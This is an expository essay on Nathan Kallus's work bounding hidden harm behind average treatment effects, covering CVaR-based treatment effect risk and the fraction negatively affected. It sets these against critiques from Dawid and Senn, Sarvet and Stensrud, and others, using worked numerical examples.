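# Nathan Kallus on bounding harm: treatment effect risk and the fraction negatively affected

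## Why an average effect can hide harm, and whether hidden harm should count

Causal inference is the part of statistics that studies the effects of actions, such as the effect of a drug on survival, a training programme on employment, or a redesigned web page on the number of people who click. Researchers usually report the average effect over a population, but an average that is zero or slightly positive can hide large gains for some people and large losses for others. Nathan Kallus, of Cornell University and Netflix, wrote two papers on how much harm an average could hide. *Treatment Effect Risk* (2022, revised for the journal *Management Science* in 2023) puts limits on the average effect among the worst-affected share of people, such as the worst-affected tenth. *What's the Harm?* (2022) puts limits on the share of people who end up worse off.

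### Terms

In both papers, each person has two potential outcomes, Y(0) without the treatment and Y(1) with it. "Treatment" means any change under study, medical or not, and higher outcomes are better. A person's individual treatment effect (ITE) is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe it, because a person either gets the treatment or does not. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

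The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean of the individual effects over the population. We can estimate it without observing both outcomes for the same person, because the mean of a difference equals the difference of the means. An experimenter who assigns the treatment by coin toss can estimate the mean of Y(1) from the people who got it and the mean of Y(0) from the people who did not, then subtract the second from the first. The same reasoning works within a group of people who share the same covariates X, which are characteristics recorded before treatment, such as age or past employment. The average effect in such a group is the conditional average treatment effect (CATE), τ(X) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X].

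All this requires that the people who got the treatment be comparable with the people who did not. The formal condition, unconfoundedness, is that who gets the treatment is independent of the potential outcomes, given the covariates. Randomization ensures this, and without it the researcher has to assume it. Kallus assumes that the propensity score, which is the probability of receiving the treatment given the covariates, lies strictly between 0 and 1, so that people of every kind can appear in both groups.

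A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the observable data determines it, so that someone with unlimited data could compute it. The ATE and the CATE are identifiable, but a quantity that depends on how Y(0) and Y(1) pair up within each person generally is not. The best substitute is a pair of sharp bounds, the narrowest limits that the distribution of the data allows. Unlike a confidence interval, which narrows as the sample grows, sharp bounds stay the same distance apart however many people the experiment enrols.

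### Identical data, different harm

Companies often compare two versions of a web page with an A/B test, which shows each version to a random part of their users. Suppose half of the users click under version A and half click under version B. Kallus points out that the change from A to B may then affect nobody, or it may turn every clicker into a non-clicker and every non-clicker into a clicker, which leaves half of the users worse off. If each user's response to A were unrelated to their response to B, a quarter would be worse off. The click rates are the same in all three cases, so a larger test would not show which one holds. Kallus concludes that nobody can seriously call a change "harmless" just because its average effect is zero.

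Kallus (2023), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, gives a second example, with outcomes on a continuous scale. In each of two populations, outcomes follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) both with and without treatment, and a fair coin decides who gets the treatment. In one population, each person's outcome with treatment, Y(1), is the negative of their outcome without it, Y(0), so the people who would have done best without treatment do worst with it. The worst-affected tenth lose 3.5 on average. In the other population, Y(1) equals Y(0), so nobody gains or loses. An analyst who sees only who got the treatment and how they fared can't tell the two populations apart.

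Neither example has covariates. With them an analyst can do somewhat better, as a constructed case with two equally large groups shows.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate without the change | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Success rate with the change | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Average effect, in percentage points | +20 | −10 | +5 |

The change lowers the success rate in group B by ten points, even though the ATE of +5 points seems to favor adopting it. At least one in ten members of group B would therefore succeed without the change and fail with it. Group A may contain such people too. Its 20-point rise could consist only of gains, or of more gains partly offset by losses, and we can't tell which from the success rates.

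### Comparing distributions is not comparing people

Economists also use distributional treatment effects, which give more detail than the average by comparing the whole distribution of outcomes with the treatment to the whole distribution without it. For example, the quantile treatment effect at the tenth percentile is the tenth percentile of Y(1) minus the tenth percentile of Y(0). This need not be the effect on the people at the bottom, because the treatment can change who is at the bottom. In the two bell-curve populations, every quantile effect is zero, although in one of them a tenth of the people are much worse off with the treatment. When the outcome is either success or failure, the two success rates describe both distributions completely, so comparing the distributions adds nothing to the ATE.

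A treatment can even improve the distribution of outcomes at every level and still leave many people worse off. In the 2022 version of *Treatment Effect Risk*, Kallus lets the mean of the second bell curve exceed that of the first and lets the correlation ρ between a person's two outcomes vary. The average effect on the worst-affected tenth is then the ATE minus 1.75 × √(2 − 2ρ). If the ATE is 1, everyone gains exactly 1 when ρ = 1, but when ρ = −1 the worst-affected tenth lose 2.5 on average and about 31% of people are worse off. In both cases, someone who preferred higher outcomes and had to draw one at random from the population would choose the treatment.

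In a 2009 survey of the econometrics of programme evaluation, Guido Imbens and Jeffrey Wooldridge noted that quantile effects are not quantiles of the individual effects, but they still recommended distributional effects. Kallus quotes their view that policy choice "should be governed by preferences of the policymaker over these distributions." There is a good case for this. A policymaker who dislikes poverty or inequality can express that dislike as a preference between two income distributions. If the distributions are the same, there are as many poor people with the policy as without it, and it is not obvious why it should matter which people they are.

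Kallus answers that this treats the policymaker as choosing between two lotteries, each of which draws at random from individuals' outcomes. Anyone concerned with equity should worry about the individuals instead. A worker who would have found a job under the old programme but finds none under the new one has lost something, even if another worker has gained exactly as much.

### Do individuals want something different?

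That answer assumes that individuals' interests differ from the preferences of someone facing the lottery. Often they do not, because individuals do not know their own potential outcomes either. A member of group A who knows only her group faces a 60% chance of success without the change and an 80% chance with it. She would choose the change for her own sake, by the same reasoning that Kallus ascribes to the policymaker. Dawid and Senn (2023) base their whole case in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* on this situation. They argue that a patient whose characteristics are known but whose prospects are unknown should get whichever treatment gives people with those characteristics the better chance of recovery.

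A member of group B would refuse the change, though, for the same reason. Kallus therefore has a strong objection to a decision maker who looks only at the +5, and that objection doesn't depend on unobservable facts. Dawid and Senn would agree that group A should get the change and group B should not. Kallus goes further for a practical reason. Operational, ethical or reputational obstacles often rule out treating people differently, so a manager must roll a change out to everyone or to no one. If everyone gets it, group A gains while group B is harmed, and the manager could identify the members of group B.

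The disagreement is about losses within a group of people who can't be told apart by any record. In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) distinguish two kinds of harm. A patient suffers counterfactual harm if their outcome with the treatment is worse than it would have been without it. A patient suffers interventionist harm if they get a treatment under which people with the same relevant characteristics do worse on average. A doctor can establish interventionist harm from an experiment, but can almost never establish counterfactual harm.

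### Is there a fact about who lost?

Dawid and Senn doubt that the pair Y(0), Y(1) exists. They think it makes sense only if the present state of the universe fixes everything that will happen, including how each patient would respond to a treatment they never get. Even then, they argue, doctors lack the information to predict those responses and must work with probabilities. Sarvet and Stensrud add a political worry. No patient will ever learn whether the treatment harmed them in the counterfactual sense, so nobody can check a policy against its results, and a regulator who adopts a counterfactual standard imposes an unverifiable metaphysics on everyone else. They say they promote neither approach.

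The best argument on the other side comes from Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, whose example Dawid and Senn set out in detail. In a drug trial, 49% of treated patients and 21% of untreated patients recover, among both men and women. In a second data set, patients chose for themselves whether to take the drug, and 70% of each sex took it. The men who chose the drug and recovered make up 49% of all men. That equals the recovery rate when every man gets the drug, so none of the men who would decline it would recover with it. By the same reasoning, none of the men who want the drug would recover without it. The drug therefore benefits 49% of men and harms 21%. For women, the figures are 28% and zero. Men and women have identical trial results but differ greatly in how many of them the drug harms, and it is hard to argue that this difference doesn't matter.

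Sarvet and Stensrud, in their *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), accept the numbers but reject the conclusion drawn from them. They argue that the treatment a patient would choose is itself a characteristic, and that group averages suffice once the analyst uses it. The drug lowers the death rate by 70 percentage points among men who want it and raises it by 70 points among men who do not. They also prove that, with data of this kind, an analyst can be certain of some counterfactual harm exactly when average effects alone are enough to be certain of harm in some group. They conclude that detecting harm does not require counterfactual reasoning.

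The proof is sound but covers only harm that the data make certain. In the A/B test where half of users click under each version, neither kind of analysis detects anything, yet up to half of the users may be worse off. Kallus wants managers to see that possibility. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) write in *Counterfactual Harm* that Kallus's key criterion for harm reduces to a negative average effect. This describes harm that an analyst can prove, as in group B, but leaves out harm that an analyst cannot rule out.

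Mueller and Pearl's deduction also depends on the trial and the second data set describing the same kind of people, which Dawid and Senn consider implausible. They cite the TARGET study of arthritis drugs, whose two halves followed nearly identical protocols in different centres. The patients in the two halves differed from the start, and results differed between the halves even among patients on the same drug, lumiracoxib. Kallus's bounds do not depend on merging data sets in this way.

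### Should a loss weigh more than a gain?

Even if there is a fact about who lost, it need not affect the decision. With a yes-or-no outcome, the ATE equals the share of people who gain minus the share who lose, so a decision maker who weighs gains and losses equally can use the ATE alone. The share who lose matters only if a loss counts for more than an equal gain. People who defend giving losses more weight cite the medical maxim "first, do no harm".

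Dawid and Senn show how giving extra weight to harm can lower the recovery rate. In their example, a doctor does not know what a male patient would have chosen, and will treat him only if the probability of benefit is more than three times the probability of harm. Those probabilities are 49% and 21%, so the doctor withholds the drug. If doctors applied this rule to all such men, the recovery rate would fall from 49% to 21%. Dawid and Senn chose the factor of three themselves, and with a factor of two the doctor would treat. But any rule that sometimes departs from the best average outcome will produce fewer recoveries when it does. Sarvet and Stensrud describe this as more people dying. They also question whether the maxim means what its users suppose. Under modern medical ethics, doctors are expected to meet a standard of due care, and they meet it by prescribing a treatment that trials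 have found to be no worse on average, even though some patients would have done better on the alternative. By that standard, contrary to Kallus, a change with zero average effect is harmless.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) offers the best recent defence of counting hidden harm. It starts from an objection by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, in which someone must choose between two games of Russian roulette, one with a 1/6 chance of death and the other with a 1/7 chance. If a life saved by the safer gun counts for half as much as a life saved by the other, and the outcomes under the two guns are independent, the calculation recommends the more dangerous gun. Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a judge's decision about bail. If defendants are released, 5/6 commit no new offence before trial. If the judge demands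 cash bail, 6/7 commit none. Under the same independence assumption, bail prevents a new offence by about 14% of defendants and causes one by about 12%. A judge who thinks coercion by the state needs a stronger justification than leniency could reasonably choose release.

The example shows that choosing the option with the lower success rate is not always wrong, but it is less clear that counterfactual harm is the reason. Bail burdens everyone who must pay it, and a judge could count that burden against bail without considering what would have happened otherwise. Koch and colleagues themselves note that an ordinary utility function also favours the option with the lower success rate if it gives that burden enough weight. The 12% also comes from the independence assumption, which no data on bail could confirm.

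### Can such a preference be consistent?

Sawant and Stensrud raise a different problem, using the example of three ways of handling latent tuberculosis. They rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (cure without side effects).

| Option | Results, by rank |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest |

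The average rank is 3.5 in every row. No matter how the outcomes pair up within patients, at least half do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switches whenever a new treatment benefits at least as many patients as it harms will move from nothing to strong to weak, ending with a treatment that is worse for most patients than the starting point. This kind of cycle can't occur in Kallus's setting, which compares only two options, but it could occur when a company runs one A/B test after another.

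Koch and colleagues convincingly answer the charge of inconsistency. The preferences become circular because each pairwise comparison brings in a different alternative. If the decision maker instead assigns one utility to each combination of a decision and all the potential outcomes, every option has an expected value, and ranking the options by that value cannot produce a circle. Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences satisfy the standard von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of rational choice. Those axioms also permit indifference to what would have happened otherwise, which Koch and colleagues state as an additional axiom. Dawid and Senn in effect accept this additional axiom and Kallus rejects it, so consistency alone cannot settle their disagreement.

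Koch and colleagues also report that data can determine the expected value of a counterfactual utility in every population only if the utility is a sum of terms that each involve a single potential outcome. When there are just two options, every utility of that kind ranks policies the same way as some ordinary utility. The rejection therefore commits Kallus to the view that, in the choice between keeping the old version and adopting the new one, a concern for individual harm can change the decision only through quantities that the data leave open. Kallus does not propose a rule for weighing those quantities against the average. The stated aim of *What's the Harm?* is to flag changes that may harm many individuals, and for that a manager needs to know how large or small the harm could be.

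## The average effect on the worst-affected share of people

If we could rank everyone in a population by their individual effect, from the largest loss to the largest gain, we could average the effects among the worst-affected tenth. Kallus calls this measure "treatment effect risk" and borrows its formal definition from finance, where conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the lowest α share of a distribution. The worst-affected tenth corresponds to α = 10%, and at α = 100% the measure equals the average treatment effect (ATE).

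### Why this average and not a simpler one

CVaR has a second definition, as the answer to a maximization problem, and the proofs below rely on it. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, derived it for losses on a portfolio. For a quantity Z of which more is better, it reads:

CVaR_α(Z) = maximum over β of { β + (1/α) × E[min(Z − β, 0)] }

Here β is a trial threshold, and min(Z − β, 0) is the shortfall of Z below β, written as a negative number, or zero if Z is above β. Raising β by a small step adds that step to the first term but also increases the shortfall of everyone below β. The sum increases as long as fewer than an α share of people lie below β, so the best threshold is the α-quantile, the value that separates the lowest α share from the rest. At that threshold, the second term is the average of Z − β among the lowest α share, so adding it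 to the quantile gives their average Z.

The quantile alone would be a simpler measure, but it ignores how bad the effects below it are. If a tenth of people lose 9 and everyone else gains 1, the ATE is zero and the 20% quantile of the individual effects is +1, but the CVaR at 20% is −4. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, illustrate another problem with quantiles using two bonds that never default together. If each defaults with a probability of 4%, the 5% quantile is no loss for each bond separately, but the loss of a whole bond for the pair. CVaR is "coherent", which means among other things that the risk of a combination never exceeds the sum of the separate risks.

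Another candidate is the average over everyone at or below the quantile. This equals CVaR when the distribution is smooth, but not when many people share the same value. In the two-group example, τ(X) is −0.1 for half of the population (group B) and +0.2 for the other half (group A). The 70% quantile is +0.2, and everyone is at or below it, so the simple tail average is the ATE, +0.05. Leaving out the people exactly at the quantile gives −0.1. CVaR takes all of group B and just enough of group A to make up 70% of the population, which gives a value between these two, about −0.014. It also changes continuously with α, whereas the simple tail average jumps from −0.1 to +0.05 as soon as α passes 50%. Kallus calls CVaR the correct generalization of an average over the lowest values, citing its continuity and coherence.

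### An upper bound from the covariates

The CVaR of the individual effects is out of reach, but τ(X) is identifiable, and so is its CVaR, which we can call the CATE-CVaR. Kallus proves that treatment effect risk is never higher than the CATE-CVaR:

CVaR_α(ITE) ≤ CVaR_α(τ(X))

The proof has four steps.

1. Fix any threshold β. The average shortfall in the population is the average, over covariate groups, of the average shortfall within each group: E[min(ITE − β, 0)] = E[ E[min(ITE − β, 0) | X] ].
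2. The function min(u − β, 0) is concave, meaning that its graph never bends upward. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average. Within each group, therefore, E[min(ITE − β, 0) | X] ≤ min(τ(X) − β, 0).
3. Average both sides over the groups, divide by α and add β. The expression that defines CVaR is now at most as large for the individual effects as for τ(X), and this holds at every β.
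4. If one curve lies on or below another everywhere, its maximum is no higher. The two maxima are the two CVaRs.

Step 2 can hide harm. Suppose that β is zero and that 30% of people in group A gain while 10% lose. The individual shortfalls average −0.1, because the gainers count as zero and can't offset the losers. But the group's average effect is +0.2, so the group has no shortfall.

Lambros and Melo (2025) point out in *Welfare at Risk* that this argument works for any variable with a finite mean, paired with its average given X, not just for treatment effects. They apply the same inequality to changes in consumers' welfare when only aggregate market data are available.

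The result also has an intuitive explanation. The CVaR of the individual effects is the lowest average effect in any subgroup that makes up an α share of the population, however we pick its members. The CATE-CVaR is the lowest average among subgroups of that size picked by their covariates alone. The first minimum is taken over more subgroups, so it can't be higher than the second.

Jeong and Namkoong (2020), in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, had already used the CVaR of τ(X) to assess whether a study's finding would hold if the population changed. One of their examples is the effect of Medicaid enrolment on doctor visits, which in 2009 data had opposite signs for Hispanic US citizens with and without a professional degree. If the mix of people changes but the outcomes of people with given covariates do not, the worst average effect over covariate-defined subgroups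 is exactly what an analyst needs. Kallus uses this quantity as an upper bound on the average effect on the worst-affected individuals.

Kallus shows that this bound is tight given τ(X) alone. Knowing only τ(X), we cannot rule out that every person's effect equals the average for their covariates, in which case the two CVaRs coincide. The rest of the data can rule this out. Yes-or-no outcomes, for example, allow sharper bounds because each individual effect must be −1, 0 or 1. In the two-group example, group B's average effect of −0.1 therefore means that at least one in ten of its members, or 5% of the population, fail because of the treatment. The average effect on the worst-affected tenth of the population is then −0.5 or lower, while the CATE-CVaR at 10% is only −0.1.

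The bound also depends on the covariates. Without any, τ(X) equals the ATE for everyone, and the bound implies only that the worst-affected people do no better than average. The bound is then zero for both bell-curve populations, although the worst-affected tenth lose 3.5 in one and nothing in the other. Adding a covariate can lower the bound but never raise it, by the same Jensen argument. Kallus notes that covariates can be useful without predicting individual effects well, since even a weak set may push the bound below zero.

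### Reading the number correctly

For the two groups, the CATE-CVaR at each share is as follows.

| Share of the population | Who is in it | CATE-CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | All of group B | −0.10 |
| 70% | Group B and two fifths of group A | −0.014 |
| 75% | Group B and half of group A | 0 |
| 100% | Everyone | +0.05 |

At most 47.5% of people can be harmed, even though the average effect in the second row is negative for the worst-affected 70%. The ATE is +5 points, so gainers outnumber losers by 5% of the population, and gainers and losers together cannot exceed 100%. The average at 70% is negative because the losses in group B outweigh the gains of the people from group A who make up the rest of that share.

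The true number of losers could be far smaller still. Suppose that 10% of group B lose, 20% of group A gain, and the change makes no difference to anyone else. This fits all the success rates. Only 5% of the population are worse off, yet the average individual effect is negative for every worst-affected share below 95%, because smaller shares include too few gainers to cancel the losses.

Jeong and Namkoong make this mistake. They give an example in which a negative effect is desirable and τ(X) follows a bell curve with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1. The average over the worst 90% is positive, and they conclude that the effect reverses "for even 90% of the study population". But only about 46% of that population have covariates for which the average effect is positive. The 56% that Kallus reports for French job seekers could be misread in the same way.

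Lambros and Melo reverse the question by fixing a loss, such as the amount that would push a household below a poverty line, and asking how many people lose at least that much. They describe the answer as the fraction of the population below the threshold, but they bound a "buffered" probability, which is the largest share of people whose average effect is as bad as the threshold. With a threshold of zero, the buffered share in the two-group example is at least 75%, although at most 47.5% of people can be worse off. Policymakers may well prefer to start from a threshold, but the buffered share does not measure how many people cross it.

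A formula in Kallus's paper helps avoid the error. The average of τ(X) between two shares α and α′ is (α′ × CVaR_α′ − α × CVaR_α) / (α′ − α). Between 50% and 70%, the average is +0.2, so the people added in the second row of the table belong to a group that benefits.

### How much worse could it be?

The upper bound proves that the harm is at least a certain size, but we cannot tell from τ(X) alone how much larger it could be. With a continuous outcome such as income, group A's average effect would be the same if a few members lost large sums and the rest gained enough to offset the losses. A lower bound therefore requires some limit on how far individual effects can differ from τ(X).

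Kallus first assumes that nobody's effect differs from the average for their covariates by more than b. The worst case then places half of the people with each X at τ(X) − b and the other half at τ(X) + b. This again follows from concavity. Between two points, a concave function lies on or above the straight line that joins them, so moving everyone to the end points makes the average shortfall as large as possible. The lower bound is the CVaR of the resulting distribution.

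For example, suppose the two group averages stay the same, but the outcome is continuous and b = 0.3. In the worst case, half of group B are at −0.4 and half at +0.2, while half of group A are at −0.1 and half at +0.5. The average effect on the worst-affected half of the population is then −0.25, so treatment effect risk at 50% lies between −0.25 and the CATE-CVaR of −0.10. If we limit only how far people can fall below their group's average, and not how much they can gain, the bound is the CATE-CVaR minus b, or −0.40, because almost everyone in group B could lose 0.4 while a few people gain a very large amount.

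A limit on the range is hard to defend, since a single exceptional person breaks it. Kallus considers a limit on the variance more plausible and easier to calibrate. If the variance of individual effects among people with covariates X is at most σ²(X), then:

CVaR_α(ITE) ≥ maximum over β of { β + (1/2α) × E[ τ(X) − β − √((τ(X) − β)² + σ²(X)) ] }

Kallus proves this by a duality argument, which also shows that the bound cannot be improved if we know only τ(X) and σ²(X). The inequality itself follows more simply, because the shortfall min(u, 0) equals (u − |u|)/2 and the average of |u| can't exceed the square root of the average of u². Substituting ITE − β for u gives the square root in the formula. With a standard deviation of 0.3 in each group, the lower bound at 50% is about −0.29, a little looser than the −0.25 from the range.

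### The role of the correlation

The variance of individual effects is itself unobservable, but most of its ingredients are not. Among people with the same covariates,

Var(ITE) = Var(Y(0)) + Var(Y(1)) − 2ρ × SD(Y(0)) × SD(Y(1)),

where SD is the standard deviation and ρ is the correlation between a person's two potential outcomes. An experiment reveals both variances, because each involves only one potential outcome. It does not reveal ρ. An analyst has to assume a value, and each value yields a different lower bound. If ρ is close to 1, the people who would do well without the treatment are the ones who do well with it, and individual effects vary little. If ρ is negative, the treatment tends to reverse people's fortunes.

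The bell-curve example shows how much the result depends on the choice. The last column gives the true average effect on the worst-affected tenth if the two outcomes jointly follow a bell curve.

| Assumed ρ | Variance of individual effects | Lower bound, worst tenth | True value, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −3.0 | −1.8 |
| 0 | 2 | −4.2 | −2.5 |
| −1 | 4 | −6.0 | −3.5 |

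The variance is largest when the correlation is −1, its lowest possible value, so the bound in the last row holds whatever the true correlation is. It needs only what already identifies τ(X) and the two variances. But it may be very loose, because it ignores the shape of the outcome distributions. For example, it allows for a population in which a tenth of people lose 6 and the rest gain about 0.67, which has the right mean and variance but is incompatible with bell-shaped outcomes.

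Assuming a higher value of ρ narrows the range, but no experiment can check the assumption, and not every value is possible. With success rates of 60% and 80%, as in group A, ρ must lie between about −0.41 and 0.61, so a perfect correlation is impossible. The lower bounds matter most when the upper bound is positive, because they then limit the size of a harm that may or may not exist. When the upper bound is negative, some harm is certain, whatever the lower bound is.

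### Which people can be named

A manager who finds a negative CATE-CVaR will want to know who is being made worse off. Kallus observes that the people with the lowest τ(X) form an identifiable group, so an analyst can describe them. This is easy if the estimate of τ(X) is a simple formula or a decision tree. Otherwise the analyst can report what fraction of the group belongs to, say, an ethnic minority, or fit a simpler model that predicts who is in it. Such a description could help in designing a better treatment.

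Kallus introduces this as a way to learn who the harmed individuals are, which overstates what it can do. In the two-group example, the analyst can identify group B, but as many as nine in ten of its members may be unaffected, and the data don't show which ones.

The group identified as worst affected also depends on what the records contain. Suppose that a change makes a tenth of the people in each of two regions lose their jobs, and that only one region records the trait that distinguishes them. The people with the lowest τ(X) will all come from that region, because the losses in the other region are averaged over everyone there. Kallus recognizes this danger and suggests including sensitive attributes such as race, or proxies for them, among the covariates. This reveals differences in average effect between the groups defined by those attributes, but it does not guarantee that the records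 predict losses equally well within each group.

Sometimes the manager can use the description to exempt group B. The same bounds apply to this new policy, with the effect on everyone in group B set to zero. The CATE-CVaR is zero for any share up to 50% and rises to +0.10 for the whole population. It is never negative, even though some members of group A may still be worse off.

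## The share of people made worse off

The fraction negatively affected (FNA) is Kallus's term for the share of people a change would harm. A manager deciding on a change may find it more natural to ask about this share than about how badly the worst-affected tenth would fare. Most of *What's the Harm?* concerns yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a job seeker finds work within six months. Each person then succeeds regardless, fails regardless, succeeds only with the change, or succeeds only without it. The FNA is the share who succeed only without it, P(Y(0) = 1, Y(1) = 0). Some statisticians call this the treatment harm rate.

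### Deriving the bounds

Let μ(X, 0) be the success rate without the change among people with covariates X, and μ(X, 1) the rate with it. The people harmed in this group are those who would succeed without the change but fail with it. They are the overlap between those who would succeed without it, a share μ(X, 0) of the group, and those who would fail with it, a share 1 − μ(X, 1). An experiment reveals both shares but doesn't determine how much the two sets overlap.

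The overlap can't be larger than the smaller set. If the two shares add up to more than 100%, the excess has to overlap, and that excess is μ(X, 0) + 1 − μ(X, 1) − 1, or −τ(X). Within each group, therefore,

max(0, −τ(X)) ≤ FNA(X) ≤ min(μ(X, 0), 1 − μ(X, 1)).

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding inequalities, which limit how two variables can combine when we know only the distribution of each. Averaging over the groups gives bounds for the population:

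E[max(0, −τ(X))] ≤ FNA ≤ E[min(μ(X, 0), 1 − μ(X, 1))].

Kallus proves that the bounds are sharp by constructing, for each bound, a population that attains it and would produce exactly the same data. He can do this because the overlap in one group does not restrict the overlap in another, so the overlap can be at its largest in every group at once, or at its smallest. Every value between the bounds is also possible.

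Within a group, the distance between the bounds equals the smallest of the success and failure rates under the two options. The FNA is therefore identifiable only if, in almost every group, one of these rates is zero. For instance, if nobody in a group succeeds without the change, the change can't harm anyone there. In Kallus's simulated example, the bounds run from 0 to 50% when the covariates don't help predict outcomes and narrow towards 25% as the covariates approach perfect prediction, though real records rarely predict outcomes that well.

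For the two groups from the earlier sections, the calculation is as follows.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone, using the groups | Everyone, ignoring the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed without the change | 60% | 50% | – | 55% |
| Fail with the change | 20% | 60% | – | 40% |
| Lower bound on the FNA | 0% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Upper bound on the FNA | 20% | 50% | 35% | 40% |

The ATE alone limits the harmed share to 47.5%. The two overall success rates lower that limit to 40%, and adding the groups lowers it to 35%. The groups matter more for the lower bound, because without them an analyst could not show that the change harms anyone.

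All of the certain harm comes from group B. Kallus describes the lower bound as the negative of the average effect among people whose τ(X) is zero or negative. That is correct only if the average is also multiplied by those people's share of the population, which here reduces the bound from 10% to 5%.

### What Kallus added

Much of this is older than Kallus's paper. James Heckman, Jeffrey Smith and Nancy Clements studied the joint distribution of potential outcomes in 1997, as did Charles Manski, and Kallus cites both papers. Yanqin Fan and Sang Soo Park published bounds on the distribution of individual effects in 2010. Kallus does not cite two earlier results from biostatistics. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) credits Gary Gadbury and colleagues with bounding the harmed share in randomized trials without covariates in 2004, and Zhang and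 colleagues with applying the Fréchet–Hoeffding inequalities within covariate groups in 2013.

The bounds for a change that applies to everyone were therefore in print nine years earlier. Kallus added the exact condition for identifiability, bounds for a switch between any two personalized policies, and the link to CVaR. His larger contribution is probably a method that estimates the bounds while tolerating errors in the fitted success rates.

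### Policies that treat only some people

If the manager can treat the groups differently, the obvious policy is to adopt the change only for group A. Compared with adopting it for nobody, this harms between zero and 20% of group A, which is at most 10% of the population.

Kallus also asks how many people would get the wrong option for them. In group A, these are again the people whom the change harms. In group B, they are the people who would succeed only with the change but don't get it. They make up at most 40% of group B, because only 40% of its members would succeed with the change. Across the population, the share given the wrong option is between zero and 30%.

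For any policy that gives each group the option with the better average, the lower bound is zero and the upper bound is the average, over the groups, of the smallest of the four success and failure rates. That upper bound equals the distance between the bounds on the FNA, so here it is 30%, the difference between 35% and 5%. Both the upper bound and this distance measure how poorly the covariates predict outcomes.

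Kallus describes everyone in this 30% as negatively affected. But two thirds of them are members of group B who miss a benefit under the status quo. Someone who thinks causing a loss is worse than withholding a gain would want the 10% and the 20% reported separately.

### From the FNA to the worst-affected share

With yes-or-no outcomes, the FNA and the ATE determine treatment effect risk, the average effect on the worst-affected α share, for every α:

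CVaR_α(ITE) = max{ −1, −FNA/α, 1 − (1 − ATE)/α }

We can see why by adding people to the worst-affected share one at a time, starting with those who lose. While α is below the FNA, everyone in the share loses and the average is −1. A larger share also includes people the change does not affect, and the average becomes −FNA/α. Once the share includes all of them, only people who gain are left outside. They make up 1 − α of the population and gain 1 each, so the total effect inside the share is ATE − (1 − α). Dividing by α gives the last term. Kallus's statement of the result misprints that term as 1 − (ATE − 1)/α, which would put the average effect above 1. The proof in the paper's appendix leads to the correct form.

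A higher FNA can only lower the CVaR, so inserting the two bounds on the FNA gives sharp bounds on the CVaR. The table compares them with the CATE-CVaR, the upper bound that uses τ(X) alone.

| Worst-affected share | CATE-CVaR | Sharp upper bound | Sharp lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.10 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| 25% | −0.10 | −0.20 | −1.00 |
| 50% | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.70 |
| 75% | 0 | −0.07 | −0.27 |

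At least 5% of the population are made worse off. They make up at least a fifth of the worst-affected quarter, so the average effect in that quarter is −0.20 or lower.

At 50%, the two upper bounds agree. Multiplying the CATE-CVaR by α, the share of people with the lowest τ(X), gives the total effect on those people per member of the population. This total is most negative when the share includes everyone whose τ(X) is negative and nobody whose τ(X) is positive. It then equals −E[max(0, −τ(X))], so the lower bound on the FNA is the largest value of −α × CATE-CVaR. In the example, that product is 0.01 at a share of 10%, 0.025 at 25%, 0.05 at 50% and zero at 75%. For yes-or-no outcomes, an analyst who has the ATE and the bounds on the FNA therefore learns nothing more about harm from the CATE-CVaR curve, so Kallus considers the curve most useful for other kinds of outcome.

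### Outcomes measured in numbers

For outcomes such as income, Kallus uses bounds that G. D. Makarov derived in the early 1980s. Suppose that 30% of a group would earn less than €1,000 a month with a programme, and 20% would earn €1,000 or less without it. Then at least 10% must earn less than €1,000 with the programme but more than €1,000 without it. The lower bound for the group is the largest value of P(Y(1) < y) − P(Y(0) ≤ y) across all incomes y, and the upper bound is 1 plus the smallest value of the same difference. As before, averaging over the groups gives the bounds for the population.

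The share of people made worse off is less informative here, because it counts a trivial loss the same as a ruinous one. If outcomes with and without treatment follow identical bell curves, the bounds run from zero to 100%, since nearly everyone could lose a tiny amount while a few people gain a lot. If the treatment raises the mean by one standard deviation, the upper bound is still 62%. That is twice the share who lose when the two potential outcomes are perfectly negatively correlated, so a correlation of −1 does not maximize the share who lose. Kallus's result also covers the share of people who lose more than a chosen amount, which is usually more sensible to count.

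### Narrowing the bounds by assumption

A range of 5% to 35% may be too wide to guide a decision, and it can't be narrowed without further assumptions. Wu, Ding and colleagues point out that the upper bound requires an extreme population. For example, the share made worse off in group B can reach 50% only if nobody in the group would succeed both with and without the change. That is hard to believe if the outcome is finding a job, because some people will find one whatever help they get.

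Wu and colleagues therefore limit the correlation ρ(X) between a person's two potential outcomes, given the covariates. For yes-or-no outcomes, the correlation determines the FNA completely:

FNA(X) = μ(X, 0) × (1 − μ(X, 1)) − ρ(X) × SD(Y(0)) × SD(Y(1)),

where each SD is the standard deviation within the group. If the correlation is zero or positive, at most 12% of group A and 30% of group B are worse off, and the upper bound for the population falls from 35% to 21%. If it is also no higher than 0.5, the lower bound rises from 5% to about 10%. Group A then certainly contains people who lose, even though its average effect is +20 points.

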